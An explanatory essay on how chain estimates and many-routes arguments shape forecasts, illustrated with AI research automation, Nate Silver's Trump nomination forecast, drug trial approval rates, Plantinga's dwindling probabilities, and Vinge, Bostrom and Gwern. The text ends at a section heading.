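# Required Steps and Alternative Routes in AI Forecasting

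## Two ways to build a forecast from its parts

Forecasters often judge a complicated event by breaking it into smaller events and estimating those. In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), they usually do this in one of two ways. In a *chain estimate*, the forecaster lists steps that must all happen and multiplies their probabilities. In a *many-routes argument*, the forecaster lists several ways the event could happen, any one of which would be enough, and concludes that the event is likely. Philosophers call the first a conjunctive argument and the second a disjunctive argument. Both appear in disputes over when AI will match human workers, whether AI progress will suddenly speed up and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Chain estimates tend to give low probabilities and many-routes arguments high ones, even when the forecasters agree on most of the facts.

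### One question, two lists

Will AI automate AI research by the end of 2028? OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described that researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, though people would still supervise it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "full automation" for a stricter condition, in which AI systems drive the entire research process. The question here has this stricter meaning.

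One way to answer is to list what full automation requires. Toner and colleagues arrange the work of AI research as a ladder, roughly in order of difficulty, and observe that full automation can come only after AI has mastered the upper rungs. Their ladder gives four required steps:

1. AI systems do the engineering, which includes coding, debugging, managing computing clusters and designing chips.
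2. They conduct experiments, from setting them up to analysing the data.
3. They supply the ideas, proposing experiments and working out what the results mean.
4. They set the strategy, choosing directions and priorities and coordinating the work.

Progress on these steps is uneven. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI is improving more slowly at generating research ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as a published human one they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. On strategy,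 OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A forecaster who goes through the steps in order finds one obstacle after another and lowers the estimate for each.

Another forecaster could start from the goal and ask how AI developers might get there. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reasons in this way about a later stage, in which AI has already automated the research and the open question is whether progress then accelerates without more hardware. The note names several possible routes to superintelligence and points out that only one of them has to work. Two of those routes could also lead to automation itself, and Chan and colleagues describe a training method that could serve as a third:

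- Developers build better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan.
- A company trains its models on records of its own research, and the improved models then produce more and better records (a "data flywheel").
- Models make their own attempts at research tasks and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research suits this method, because an agent can change an AI system and quickly measure the result.

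Suppose a forecaster gives every item on both lists a 50% probability and treats the items as independent. The probability that all four steps happen is then about 6%, while the probability that at least one of the three routes works is about 88%. Adding a fifth step at 50% would lower the first probability to 3%, and adding a fourth route at 50% would raise the second to 94%. The question is the same in each case, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of list and the careless use of 50% for every item.

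### The rules for "all" and "at least one"

Engineers who study how machines fail use the same arithmetic, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) sets it out. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term is a *conditional probability*, the probability that B happens if A has happened. The *unconditional probability* of B is its probability without any assumption about A. With more than two steps, each new factor is the probability that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded.

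A forecaster using more careful numbers for the same four steps might give engineering 95%, conducting experiments 90% if AI can do the engineering, ideas 70% if it can do both, and strategy 80% if it can do all three. The chain estimate is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 48%. The same forecaster might give strategy only 50% without assuming that AI can do the other three, since a system without ideas of its own would make a poor research director. But multiplying by 50% instead of 80% would lower the estimate to about 30% and count the same difficulty twice, because the 70% for ideas already accounts for the cases in which AI can't produce them. This kind of mistake is one source of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy.

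Forecasters sometimes collect conditional probabilities directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasting experts estimated how likely AI was to soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Their estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. If AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level, the probability that it does so and that progress then speeds up this much is 50% × 18%, or 9%. The total probability of such a speed-up is somewhat higher, because it could also happen without AI reaching that level.

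For routes, the easiest calculation runs through failure. At least one route works unless every route fails, so

P(at least one works) = 1 − P(every route fails).

The probability that every route fails is a product of conditional probabilities. Suppose scaffolding has a 30% chance of being enough. If it fails, the data flywheel has a 25% chance, and if both fail, learning from attempts has a 20% chance. The probability that all three fail is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 42%, so the probability of automation by at least one route is 58%. The 25% and 20% figures must assume that the earlier routes have failed. Scaffolding's failure may be a sign that the remaining problems are hard for any method, in which case the other routes deserve less confidence than they would on their own.

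Two events are *independent* if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Conditional and unconditional probabilities are then equal, so both rules can use unconditional ones. A forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the required steps, or multiplies the probabilities that each alternative route fails and subtracts the result from one. Many published forecasts use these simpler forms, which are correct only if the parts are independent. A forecaster has to argue for independence because listing the parts does not establish it.

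### Limits that hold under any dependence

Some limits hold regardless of how the parts are connected. The probability that all the steps happen is no higher than that of the least likely step. The probability that at least one route works is no lower than that of the most likely route, and no higher than the sum of all the routes' probabilities, capped at 100%. The table applies the rules to two events, A with a probability of 60% and B with 30%.

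| Event | If A and B are independent | Possible range under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | 0% to 30% |
| At least one of A and B | 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 72% | 60% to 90% |

If B never happens without A, the probability of both is 30% and the probability of at least one is 60%. If A and B can't both happen, those probabilities are 0% and 90%. A forecaster who doesn't know how A and B are connected can give only the ranges in the last column.

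The ranges narrow when the steps are very likely. Four steps at 90% each have at least a 60% chance of all happening, however they are connected, because each fails 10% of the time and the four failures together can cover at most 40% of the possibilities. For routes, adding up the probabilities gives a quick upper estimate. NASA notes that the sum is accurate for independent events with probabilities below about 10%. Two such routes at 5% each add up to 10%, and the exact figure is 9.75%. The sum is no use for the three routes at 50%, because it comes to 150%.

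### The same event in either form

A chain fails if any one of its steps fails, so every chain estimate is also a many-routes argument for the opposite outcome. In the example, the 48% chance that AI manages all four steps is the same judgement as a 52% chance that it fails at least one. Someone who doubts that automation will come by 2028 can say either that four things must all go right or that any one of four failures would prevent it. A many-routes estimate can also be turned into a chain estimate. Automation misses the date only if all three routes fail, and the 42% probability of that is a chain estimate in the doubter's favour. Engineers make the same switch when they turn a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that would cause an accident, into a "success tree" that shows how to prevent it.

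The two calculations gave 48% and 58% for the same event. A forecaster can have only one probability for an event at a given time, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong, or one of the lists must be incomplete. Perhaps the forecaster has overlooked a route or given the data flywheel too high a probability. Calculating the forecast both ways and comparing the results is an easy way to find such mistakes.

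Most real cases mix "and" with "or". The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* treats the two pure forms as simplifications and gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if another one holds alone. The frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss have this mixed structure, because getting past an obstacle may be a required step with more than one way to do it. For instance, long training runs might hold back an acceleration of AI progress, but developers might get around them by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training more efficient.

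A mixed event can also be written correctly in more than one way. Suppose that automation needs engineering, and also needs ideas from either scaffolding or a data flywheel. This can be written as "engineering, and (scaffolding or flywheel)" or as "(engineering and scaffolding) or (engineering and flywheel)". If the probabilities are independent, at 90% for engineering, 50% for scaffolding and 40% for the flywheel, the first version gives 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The second version has two routes, at 45% and 36%, that share the same engineering step. Adding them and subtracting the 18% of cases in which both work also gives 63%.

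Calling an event "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" does not determine its probability. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a shopping trip. Mary will go to the supermarket if she is hungry, is thirsty, or needs a coffee machine, which makes the trip sound likely. But she will go only if she has money, needs something, and finds the shop open, which makes it sound doubtful. If the shop has a 40% chance of being open, the probability of a purchase cannot exceed 40%, however many reasons she has to go. One commenter called the title's choice a false dichotomy, since such an event can logically be written in either form. The post also quotes Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who said in 2011 that people can rephrase any prediction to make it sound as if it requires endlessly many conditions.

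A forecast can allow for several routes to an event and still find it less likely than not. Forethought's note tentatively estimates only a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware. The note objects to treating computing power as a "weakest link" that stops everything else. It offers a "strongest link" picture in which the best of several routes sets the pace, so the case against an explosion holds only if a shortage of computing power blocks every route. This makes an explosion likelier than a simple bottleneck argument would suggest.

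### Why the deadline matters

A route that first works in 2031 is too late for a forecast "by the end of 2028". Suppose that two independent routes each have a 90% chance of working eventually, but only a 20% and a 10% chance of working before the deadline. The chance that at least one works is 99% eventually but only 28% by the deadline. It is especially easy to confuse these two probabilities when arguing from many routes, because "there are several ways to do it" is usually a claim about what is possible at all. Routes can differ greatly in speed. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use improved AI software for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically takes years to manufacture and build. A new chip factory might be an excellent route to automation by 2040 but add almost nothing to the chance of automation by 2028.

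A chain of steps can miss a deadline even when each step would easily meet it alone. If three steps must happen in order, and each is certain to succeed but equally likely to take six months or a year, there is a 50% chance that all three fit into two years, because at most one can be slow. AI development has some delays of this kind. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can take three months or more, so the two years before the end of 2028 have room for at most eight such runs in a row.

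Which steps are required also depends on the forecast date. If working around an obstacle would take ten years, overcoming it directly is a required step in a forecast for 2028 but only one of several options in a forecast for 2045. Forecasters therefore can't adapt a chain estimate from a near date to a distant one just by raising each probability a little, because some of its steps may no longer be required.

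Deliberate delay matters for the same reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption makes the forecast a conditional probability, because a long enough pause in AI development could delay every technical route past 2027 without closing any of them.

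## Chains of required steps and the multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver had divided the contest into stages and given Trump even odds of getting through each. Trump won the nomination, and the forecast became the standard example of a mistaken chain estimate. The example is useful because Silver published his estimate for each stage as well as the overall figure, so critics could compare the individual estimates with what happened.

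### Trump's six stages

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, lists the stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive:

1. The free-for-all
2. Heightened scrutiny
3. Iowa and New Hampshire, the first states to vote
4. The winnowing of the field
5. The accumulation of delegates
6. The endgame, which could mean a fight at the party convention

Silver put Trump's chance of passing each stage at 50% at best. Six factors of 50% multiply to 1.6%, or roughly 2%.

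By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and the two that remained implied a 25% chance of the nomination. Yudkowsky reports in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put it at 74%. He notes that a forecaster would need something like a 90% chance that Trump collected enough delegates and an 80% chance that he then won at the convention to reach a figure like that.

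Trump's victory does not by itself refute the 2%, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital's entry concedes that a low number may have been reasonable in August 2015 and places the mistake in the last two stages. Even for those stages, the comparison with the markets is imperfect, because Silver's 50% had to cover every way Trump might have got through the first four, including narrow escapes, while the markets in March priced only the way that had occurred. Still, the gap between 25% and 74% is too wide to dismiss. Using 74% for the last two stages together, and leaving the other four at 50% each, raises the forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%.

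Silver had moved away from the chain before then. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver was giving Trump 12 or 13% in early January, before anyone had voted. The chain would have implied only about 6%, even if Trump had already completed both pre-Iowa stages. In a post-mortem that May, Silver explained that the early percentages were "subjective odds" and did not come from a statistical model. He thought the modern nomination process, which dates only from 1972, had produced too little data to build one.

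The post-mortem also suggested that 10–12% would have been a better starting figure. Wang (2016), who ran a rival forecasting site, criticised the new figure in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* as high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to keep Silver credible, and pointed out that the polls had long favoured Trump. The revision still shows how sensitive a chain is to its inputs. If the last two stages have a combined probability of 74%, raising each of the first four from 50% to 62% is enough to bring the total to 11%.

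### Yudkowsky's three errors

Yudkowsky had previously called this pattern the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. People who have learned to avoid it know that every added condition lowers a probability, so they may trust an estimate made by multiplying many probabilities. Yudkowsky's later name, the multiple-stage fallacy, covers three errors that usually make such estimates too low.

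The most important mistake, in Yudkowsky's view, is multiplying unconditional probabilities. If a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the probability of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one third, because the first blue bean shows that the whole jar is blue and the other 99 draws are then certain. Multiplying together the one-in-three chances of each draw considered alone would instead give a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point. Few real chains are this extreme, but an early success often removes some of the doubt about later steps.

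The rule is hard to follow even for someone who understands conditional probability, as Silver certainly did. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver pictured the spring of 2016 using the beliefs of August 2015, when Trump seemed a weak candidate, and did not picture a world in which Trump had just won four times. When people only imagine a surprising success, they tend to change their minds too little, and less than they would if they saw it happen. A forecaster can therefore label every probability "conditional" and still give numbers close to the unconditional probabilities.

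Another error is to treat a step as required when the outcome could happen without it. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital's entry does identify one instance, the convention fight in the sixth stage, which never took place because Trump had won enough delegates in the fifth. One could equally call this a bad conditional probability, because a candidate who already has a majority of the delegates has a close to 100% chance of surviving the endgame. A candidate without a majority might still have won at the convention, so the fifth stage may not have been strictly required.

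The last error is that people prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. Suppose the correct probability of some outcome is 90%, and someone divides it into 24 conditions that must all hold. If they give each condition 95%, which sounds generous, the outcome gets only 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each condition about 99.6%, and few people would write down such a number 24 times. Even with ten stages, a forecaster who is uncomfortable going above 80% on any of them can't get more than 11%.

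Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, and that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk. They have learned that events given a 90% chance often happen less than 90% of the time, so they write 70% instead. Some commenters on the post answered that overconfidence is the more common fault and a little extra caution does no harm, but lowering the probability of each step does not make the final forecast cautious. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages, and the resulting 2% forecast was a confident prediction that Trump would lose.

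### Why imagined successes teach too little

How much does each error matter? Discussions of the fallacy often put the most stress on missed alternatives, but there is a good argument that under-updating does more damage. The full probability of an outcome has two parts:

P(outcome) = P(outcome with every listed step) + P(outcome without at least one of them).

A chain estimate leaves out the probability that the outcome happens without all of the steps. In many chains this probability is small, because the outcome is very unlikely unless most of the steps occur. If a chain gives 10% and all the alternatives together add 1%, the omission barely changes the forecast. By contrast, underestimating the conditional probabilities introduces an error at every step after the first, and multiplication compounds these errors. Raising each of five factors from 50% to 70% makes the product more than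 five times as large.

These errors tend to point in the same direction because the forecaster bases all the estimates on the same view of the world. Someone who believes that institutions resist outsiders will give a political newcomer poor odds with donors, with party officials and at the convention. When asked to suppose that the newcomer has won over the donors, this person changes that one fact but keeps the general belief about institutions, which the supposed success should weaken. Such broad intuitions are hard to revise on demand, particularly in response to a hypothetical.

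Even a forecaster who has allowed for such intuitions faces a further difficulty. People usually calculate the probability of an obscure event because somebody else thinks it likely, so each success along the chain is also evidence that the other person has the better model. Suppose a trader bets against the market price of Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, for unrelated reasons, and loses each time. The losses show that the market predicts better than the trader, though not why, so the trader should hesitate to bet against the market price of Boeing on Thursday, despite having learned nothing about aircraft.

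To see the size of this effect, suppose that a forecaster's model gives every stage of a chain a 50% chance of success, a rival's model gives every stage 90%, and the forecaster allows a 20% chance that the rival's model is right. Four successes in a row are about ten times as likely under the rival's model, so they raise the chance that the rival is right from 20% to about 72%. The forecaster's probability for a fifth success should then be 79%, up from 58% for the first. An estimate for the whole chain, made in advance, has to include this rise. This is awkward because the forecaster must defer to a way of thinking that he or she does not share and may not be able to reconstruct.

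Image generators now make pictures people enjoy, although this requires getting many things right, including hands, birds, composition and pleasing combinations of colours. Multiplying the chances of mastering each would have made success look hopeless. Image generators succeeded partly because the problems were not independent, since a method that learns to draw birds from examples can also learn to draw hands. Developers could also keep improving the technology after failures, because the early generators' bizarre images did little harm. A forecast that allows only one attempt at each step will be too pessimistic about technologies that allow many, although it may suit cases where the first serious failure is final.

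### In defence of multiplying

The product rule is a theorem, so if every step is required and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, the product is correct however small it is. This makes "multiple-stage fallacy" a risky name. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that it blurs the difference between dividing an event into stages, which is harmless, and making particular mistakes while doing so. They said the label lets a critic call a chain fallacious without finding anything wrong with it.

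In his post, Yudkowsky called an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" instance of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the probability of success for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He multiplied together the chances of avoiding each of around thirty possible failures.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote to the original estimate had explained. For example, the probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. Kaufman also saw no important alternative to the main route of scanning the frozen brain and running it as a computer simulation. Kaufman put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect tissue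 during freezing are toxic.

Kaufman accepted more of the criticism about middling guesses. The first version of the estimate had so many categories of "other" failures that together they gave a 75% chance of something unspecified going wrong. A later version cut most of this and dropped the steps that were nearly certain to succeed. Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would justify signing up, and so denied having been a motivated sceptic.

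On under-updating, Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine several successes and fully absorb what they would imply, and called this a reason to take such predictions "less seriously". Kaufman had made some allowance for the problem, giving a low probability that the cost of running the simulation would be the obstacle, because a society able to scan a brain would probably have very cheap computers. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed that much more allowance was needed. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and long-term storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds at nearly all the later steps. To include that, Kaufman would have had to reconsider every later number in light of one unexpected explanation.

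Kaufman still recommends the method, because a single guess about a large, uncertain event has little basis and a list makes the forecaster think about each part. It can also protect against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they usually do. In the discussion of Kaufman's reply, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments and identified unusually accurate forecasters, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time". This is only one person's recollection, quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, but it counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

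There isn't much evidence on the other side either. Yudkowsky's post relies on Silver's forecast and Kaufman's, and nobody knows yet whether Kaufman's was wrong. To find out whether chains usually give probabilities that are too low, someone would have to collect many of them, including forgotten ones that correctly predicted failure. Until then, the fair way to criticise a chain is to identify a step that isn't required or a conditional probability that is too low.

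### Drug trials, where the rates are known

Kaufman pointed out that businesses routinely use chains to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those from an advertisement to a purchase. They measure the proportion who continue at each step and multiply those proportions. Analysts estimate a new drug's chance of approval in the same way. The drug normally has to pass a Phase 1 trial for safety, a Phase 2 trial to see whether it works against a given condition, and a Phase 3 trial in a larger population, so analysts multiply the success rates.

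*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes one such analysis, which covered 9,985 transitions between phases from 2006 to 2015. It found that 63.2% of drug programmes in Phase 1 advanced to Phase 2, 30.7% of those in Phase 2 advanced to Phase 3, and 49.6% of those in Phase 3 won approval. Multiplying the three rates gives 9.6%.

This chain avoids the errors on Yudkowsky's list almost automatically. The analysts calculated the Phase 3 success rate only from drugs that had reached Phase 3, so it is already a conditional probability, and nobody had to imagine what passing the earlier trials would reveal. They took the numbers from records, which removes the tendency to guess middling probabilities. Regulators, rather than the forecaster, decided what the steps were.

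Analysts can also test the method by following drugs through every phase and counting how many win approval. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, did this with records of more than 21,000 compounds. They found that 13.8% of programmes ended in approval when they traced whole development paths, but got 6.9% when they multiplied separate phase rates from the same data. They attribute such differences to missing records; with complete records, the two methods would agree. If a database has no Phase 2 trial for an approved drug, the phase-by-phase method misses that success, while the path method counts the drug as having passed Phase 2.

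Some of those gaps are real. Wong and colleagues mention the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which Biogen took straight from Phase 1 to Phase 3 after impressive early results. Even in such a regulated process, a step that looks compulsory can sometimes be skipped.

A chain of average success rates can also be wrong for a particular drug. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer programmes reached approval, compared with 33.4% of programmes for vaccines against infectious diseases. Programmes that used biological markers to choose trial patients succeeded 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.5% for those that did not. A forecast for one vaccine should use the rates for vaccines, because the type of drug affects the chance of success in all three phases.

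AI forecasters have no such records. They can't count how often civilisations that automated their engineering failed to automate their research strategy, because there are no past cases to count. The numbers in an AI chain, like Silver's, are judgements about events that will happen once, so they are open to all the errors that measurement removes from the drug figures.

### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

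Philosophers of religion argued about the same calculation long before Silver's forecast. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, argued that historical evidence alone can't make the central doctrines of Christianity very probable. The historical argument needs a series of claims, each conditional on the ones before: that God exists, that God would want to reveal something to humanity, that Jesus's teachings can be read as containing the doctrines, that Jesus rose from the dead, that God thereby endorsed the teachings, and that the church has preserved them correctly. Plantinga gave these claims probabilities of around 0.8 or 0.9, which he considered generous, and multiplied them to get 0.35. He called this the problem of "dwindling probabilities".

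The philosopher Richard Swinburne, in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, objected that the same reasoning would discredit any long argument in history or science. If someone draws 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100 and all of them are red, it seems reasonable to be 90% sure that the remaining ten are red too. But that conclusion requires ten steps, whose probabilities must average more than 98% for their product to be 90%. Such high numbers are justified here because the claims support one another and the evidence supports them all. William Lane Craig, another philosopher of religion, makes a similar point about astronomers' conclusion that Cygnus X-1 is a black hole. The conclusion depends on half a dozen assumptions about physics and the object itself, and giving each of them 90% would make it appear only slightly more likely than not.

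Timothy and Lydia McGrew identified a different fault, which concerns when the forecaster takes the evidence into account. Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, explains that Plantinga estimated the probability of God's existence from general background knowledge and then used that figure as an upper limit on the probability of every claim that depended on God's existence. But the historical evidence for the resurrection, if it is any good, is also evidence that God exists, so it raises the limit. McGrew compares this to receiving an email from a stranger in Croatia, a country the recipient has never heard of. Before the email arrived, the recipient would have thought it unlikely that any Croatian existed. It would be absurd to keep that low probability as an upper limit on the chance that this Croatian wrote the email, because the email is good evidence both that Croatians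 exist and that this one wrote it.

Craig summarizes the McGrews' point as saying that the probability of the whole set of claims can rise as evidence accumulates. This is consistent with the rule that a combination can't be more probable than its least probable part, because the rule compares probabilities on the same evidence. Plantinga had compared an early estimate of one claim with a later estimate of the rest. According to Craig, Plantinga accepted this analysis and said the objection applied only to how Swinburne had first put the argument.

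A narrower dispute remained about how strong the evidence is. In 2009 the philosopher Thomas Crisp argued that the historical evidence could hardly be more than about twice as likely if God exists as if God does not. A ratio of two to one raises a 50% probability that God exists to only 67%, and the resurrection can't be more probable than that. McGrew replied that Crisp had not examined the evidence and that the true ratio might be far higher. A ratio of 100 to one would raise the probability from 50% to 99%.

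An AI forecaster can repeat Plantinga's mistake by estimating the early steps once and never updating them. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of mastering the engineering work of AI research, and two years later an AI system designs, runs and interprets a series of original experiments. This is mainly evidence about the later steps, but it also shows that AI has largely mastered the engineering. If the forecaster updates only the later steps, the total probability will be too low because it still includes the old 60%.

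Swinburne's other objection was that the doctrines might be true even if some of the intermediate claims were false. Plantinga had acknowledged this, writing that the true probability was "equal to or greater than" the product, but did not develop the point. A blog post, Secular Frontier's *In Defense of Dwindling Probability*, illustrates it with a lawn. There is an 80% chance of rain this afternoon and, if it rains, a 90% chance that the lawn will be wet this evening, which gives 72%. But the lawn also has a sprinkler, with a 90% chance of running and a 90% chance of wetting the grass if it does, which gives 81%. Since either route can wet the lawn, the probability that it will be wet is about 95%, provided the sprinkler runs on a timer regardless of the weather and the two routes are otherwise independent.

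Each of the two products is only a lower bound, and we can't tell from the 72% how far above it the true probability is. The post, which uses chain arguments against Christian claims, accepts Swinburne's logic but denies that it applies everywhere. Some conclusions could realistically have come about by only one route, and for those the product is the full estimate. Anyone who offers a chain estimate as a forecast, rather than just a minimum, therefore has to show that the other routes are impossible or have negligible probability.

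## Arguments that some route will work, and how they go wrong

Pointing out that a chain estimate has missed some routes is an incomplete objection, because those routes may be hopeless. Writers on AI have often listed several ways to reach a goal and treated the number of ways as a reason for confidence, without estimating how likely any of them was to work.

### Vinge's four means and Bostrom's five paths

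The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He listed four ways this might happen:

- Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- People and computers become so closely linked that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
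- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge remarked in passing that having several means was another reason to expect the event. But he gave no probability for any of them, and his dates (he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030) rested largely on computer hardware steadily improving. The first three means depended on hardware too. Vinge himself noted that a minority of researchers suspected single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and all three means would fail together.

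Vinge did avoid another mistake by listing four routes instead of relying on his favourite. He thought that linking people with computers was probably much easier than building AI, and that the Internet might produce superhuman intelligence first. AI has since advanced far more than the other three, so a forecast based only on his favourite would look much worse today than one that allowed for all four.

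The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online discussion of the book, summarises the relevant chapter. Bostrom names five possible paths: AI, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in great detail and running it as a computer model), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He argues that having several paths makes it more likely that at least one will lead to superintelligence.

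This is correct, but the increase may be tiny, and Bostrom did not rate his five paths equally. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he thought brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence and biological enhancement capable of only a weak form of it. Enhancement and better organisations could also speed up work on AI and emulation. That leaves AI and whole brain emulation as the strong candidates, and experts disagreed sharply about emulation. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46% of the participants from conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, but nobody in the group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI authors did.

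### Gwern's case for asking whether any design works

In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern turns the many-routes argument into a general rule. Suppose a machine needs component C, which needs B, which needs A, and a critic shows that A will probably not work. That is a good reason not to build this machine, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody will achieve the machine's purpose within ten years, because engineers can replace A or redesign the system so that it needs nothing like A. A forecaster has to consider every design that could work, and leaving some out makes the forecast too low.

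In one of Gwern's examples, a critic of the first balloons or aeroplanes could have been right that they would never lead to birdlike flight, but wrong to conclude that people could not fly. Similarly, engineers could not keep shrinking vacuum tubes, but computers kept shrinking because transistors replaced the tubes. Gwern suggests that a long exponential trend is often a stack of S-shaped curves, in which each technology improves, levels off and gives way to another. Proving that the current technology will soon level off therefore does not prove that the trend will end.

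Almost all of Gwern's examples are successes, which makes the rule look more reliable than it is. Some of them also had unusual resources. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme could pursue several methods at once because, as Gwern says, money was no object. One would also need to count the technologies that had several promising designs but never arrived to find out how often "some design will work" is a good forecast.

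Gwern allows two exceptions. The first is a law of nature that rules out every design at once. Cryonics, for example, could not work if the information in a brain disappeared within hours of death, because no later technology could recover it. The limit must apply to the goal itself, not just to one way of reaching it. Some people have argued that AI can't become dangerous because many important problems are "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Gwern accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion, because the hardest cases may never come up, an approximate answer may be good enough, and a small advantage in ability can matter a great deal in a competition.

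The other exception is a step with only one known method. Gwern compares two ways of producing human genomes with many desirable traits. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, create embryos, select the best, turn their cells back into eggs and sperm, and repeat the cycle many times. Gwern thinks there is probably only one effective way to control the cells, so the plan fails if that step does. In genome synthesis, scientists would write an entire genome from scratch. They have many methods of joining the chemical units of DNA, and when one stalls another can take over, so costs have kept falling. Gwern bet on synthesis even though embryo selection had a considerable head start.

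The comparison is persuasive about writing DNA, but a synthetic genome must also work inside a cell and produce a healthy person, and its designers must know which genetic variants to include. If any of those steps has only one method, synthesis could fail there, just as embryo selection could fail at the stem cell step. Forecasters therefore need to check every step for alternatives. Gwern's checklist for them includes how many ways there are to build each component and whether any step is a serious bottleneck with no apparent way round it.

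### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Many-routes arguments can give estimates that are too high, for the same reason that chain estimates can be too low. Suppose an outcome could come about in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 3%, for a total of 30%. A forecaster who gives each way 8%, which still seems low, gets 80%. This is the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. A preference for middling numbers makes people write 95% when they should write 99.6%, and 8% when they should write 3%.

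When the routes are mutually exclusive, a large enough exaggeration shows up as a total above 100%. At 11% each, the ten routes would add up to 110%. The formula for independent routes never gives a result above 100%, so exaggeration can't be detected this way. It gives 69% for ten routes at 11% each and 97% for thirty, and both answers look reasonable.

People rarely do either calculation. An outcome may have more possible routes than anyone could list, so they say that "the case is disjunctive" and leave the audience to infer a high probability. Any overestimate then stays hidden, because critics have no numbers to dispute. Vinge and Bostrom both left the size of the effect open in this way, so readers have to examine the routes for themselves. This doesn't make them wrong, since the fallacy requires someone to overrate the routes, and a few strong routes can make an outcome likely.

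### Is the route complete, and is it distinct?

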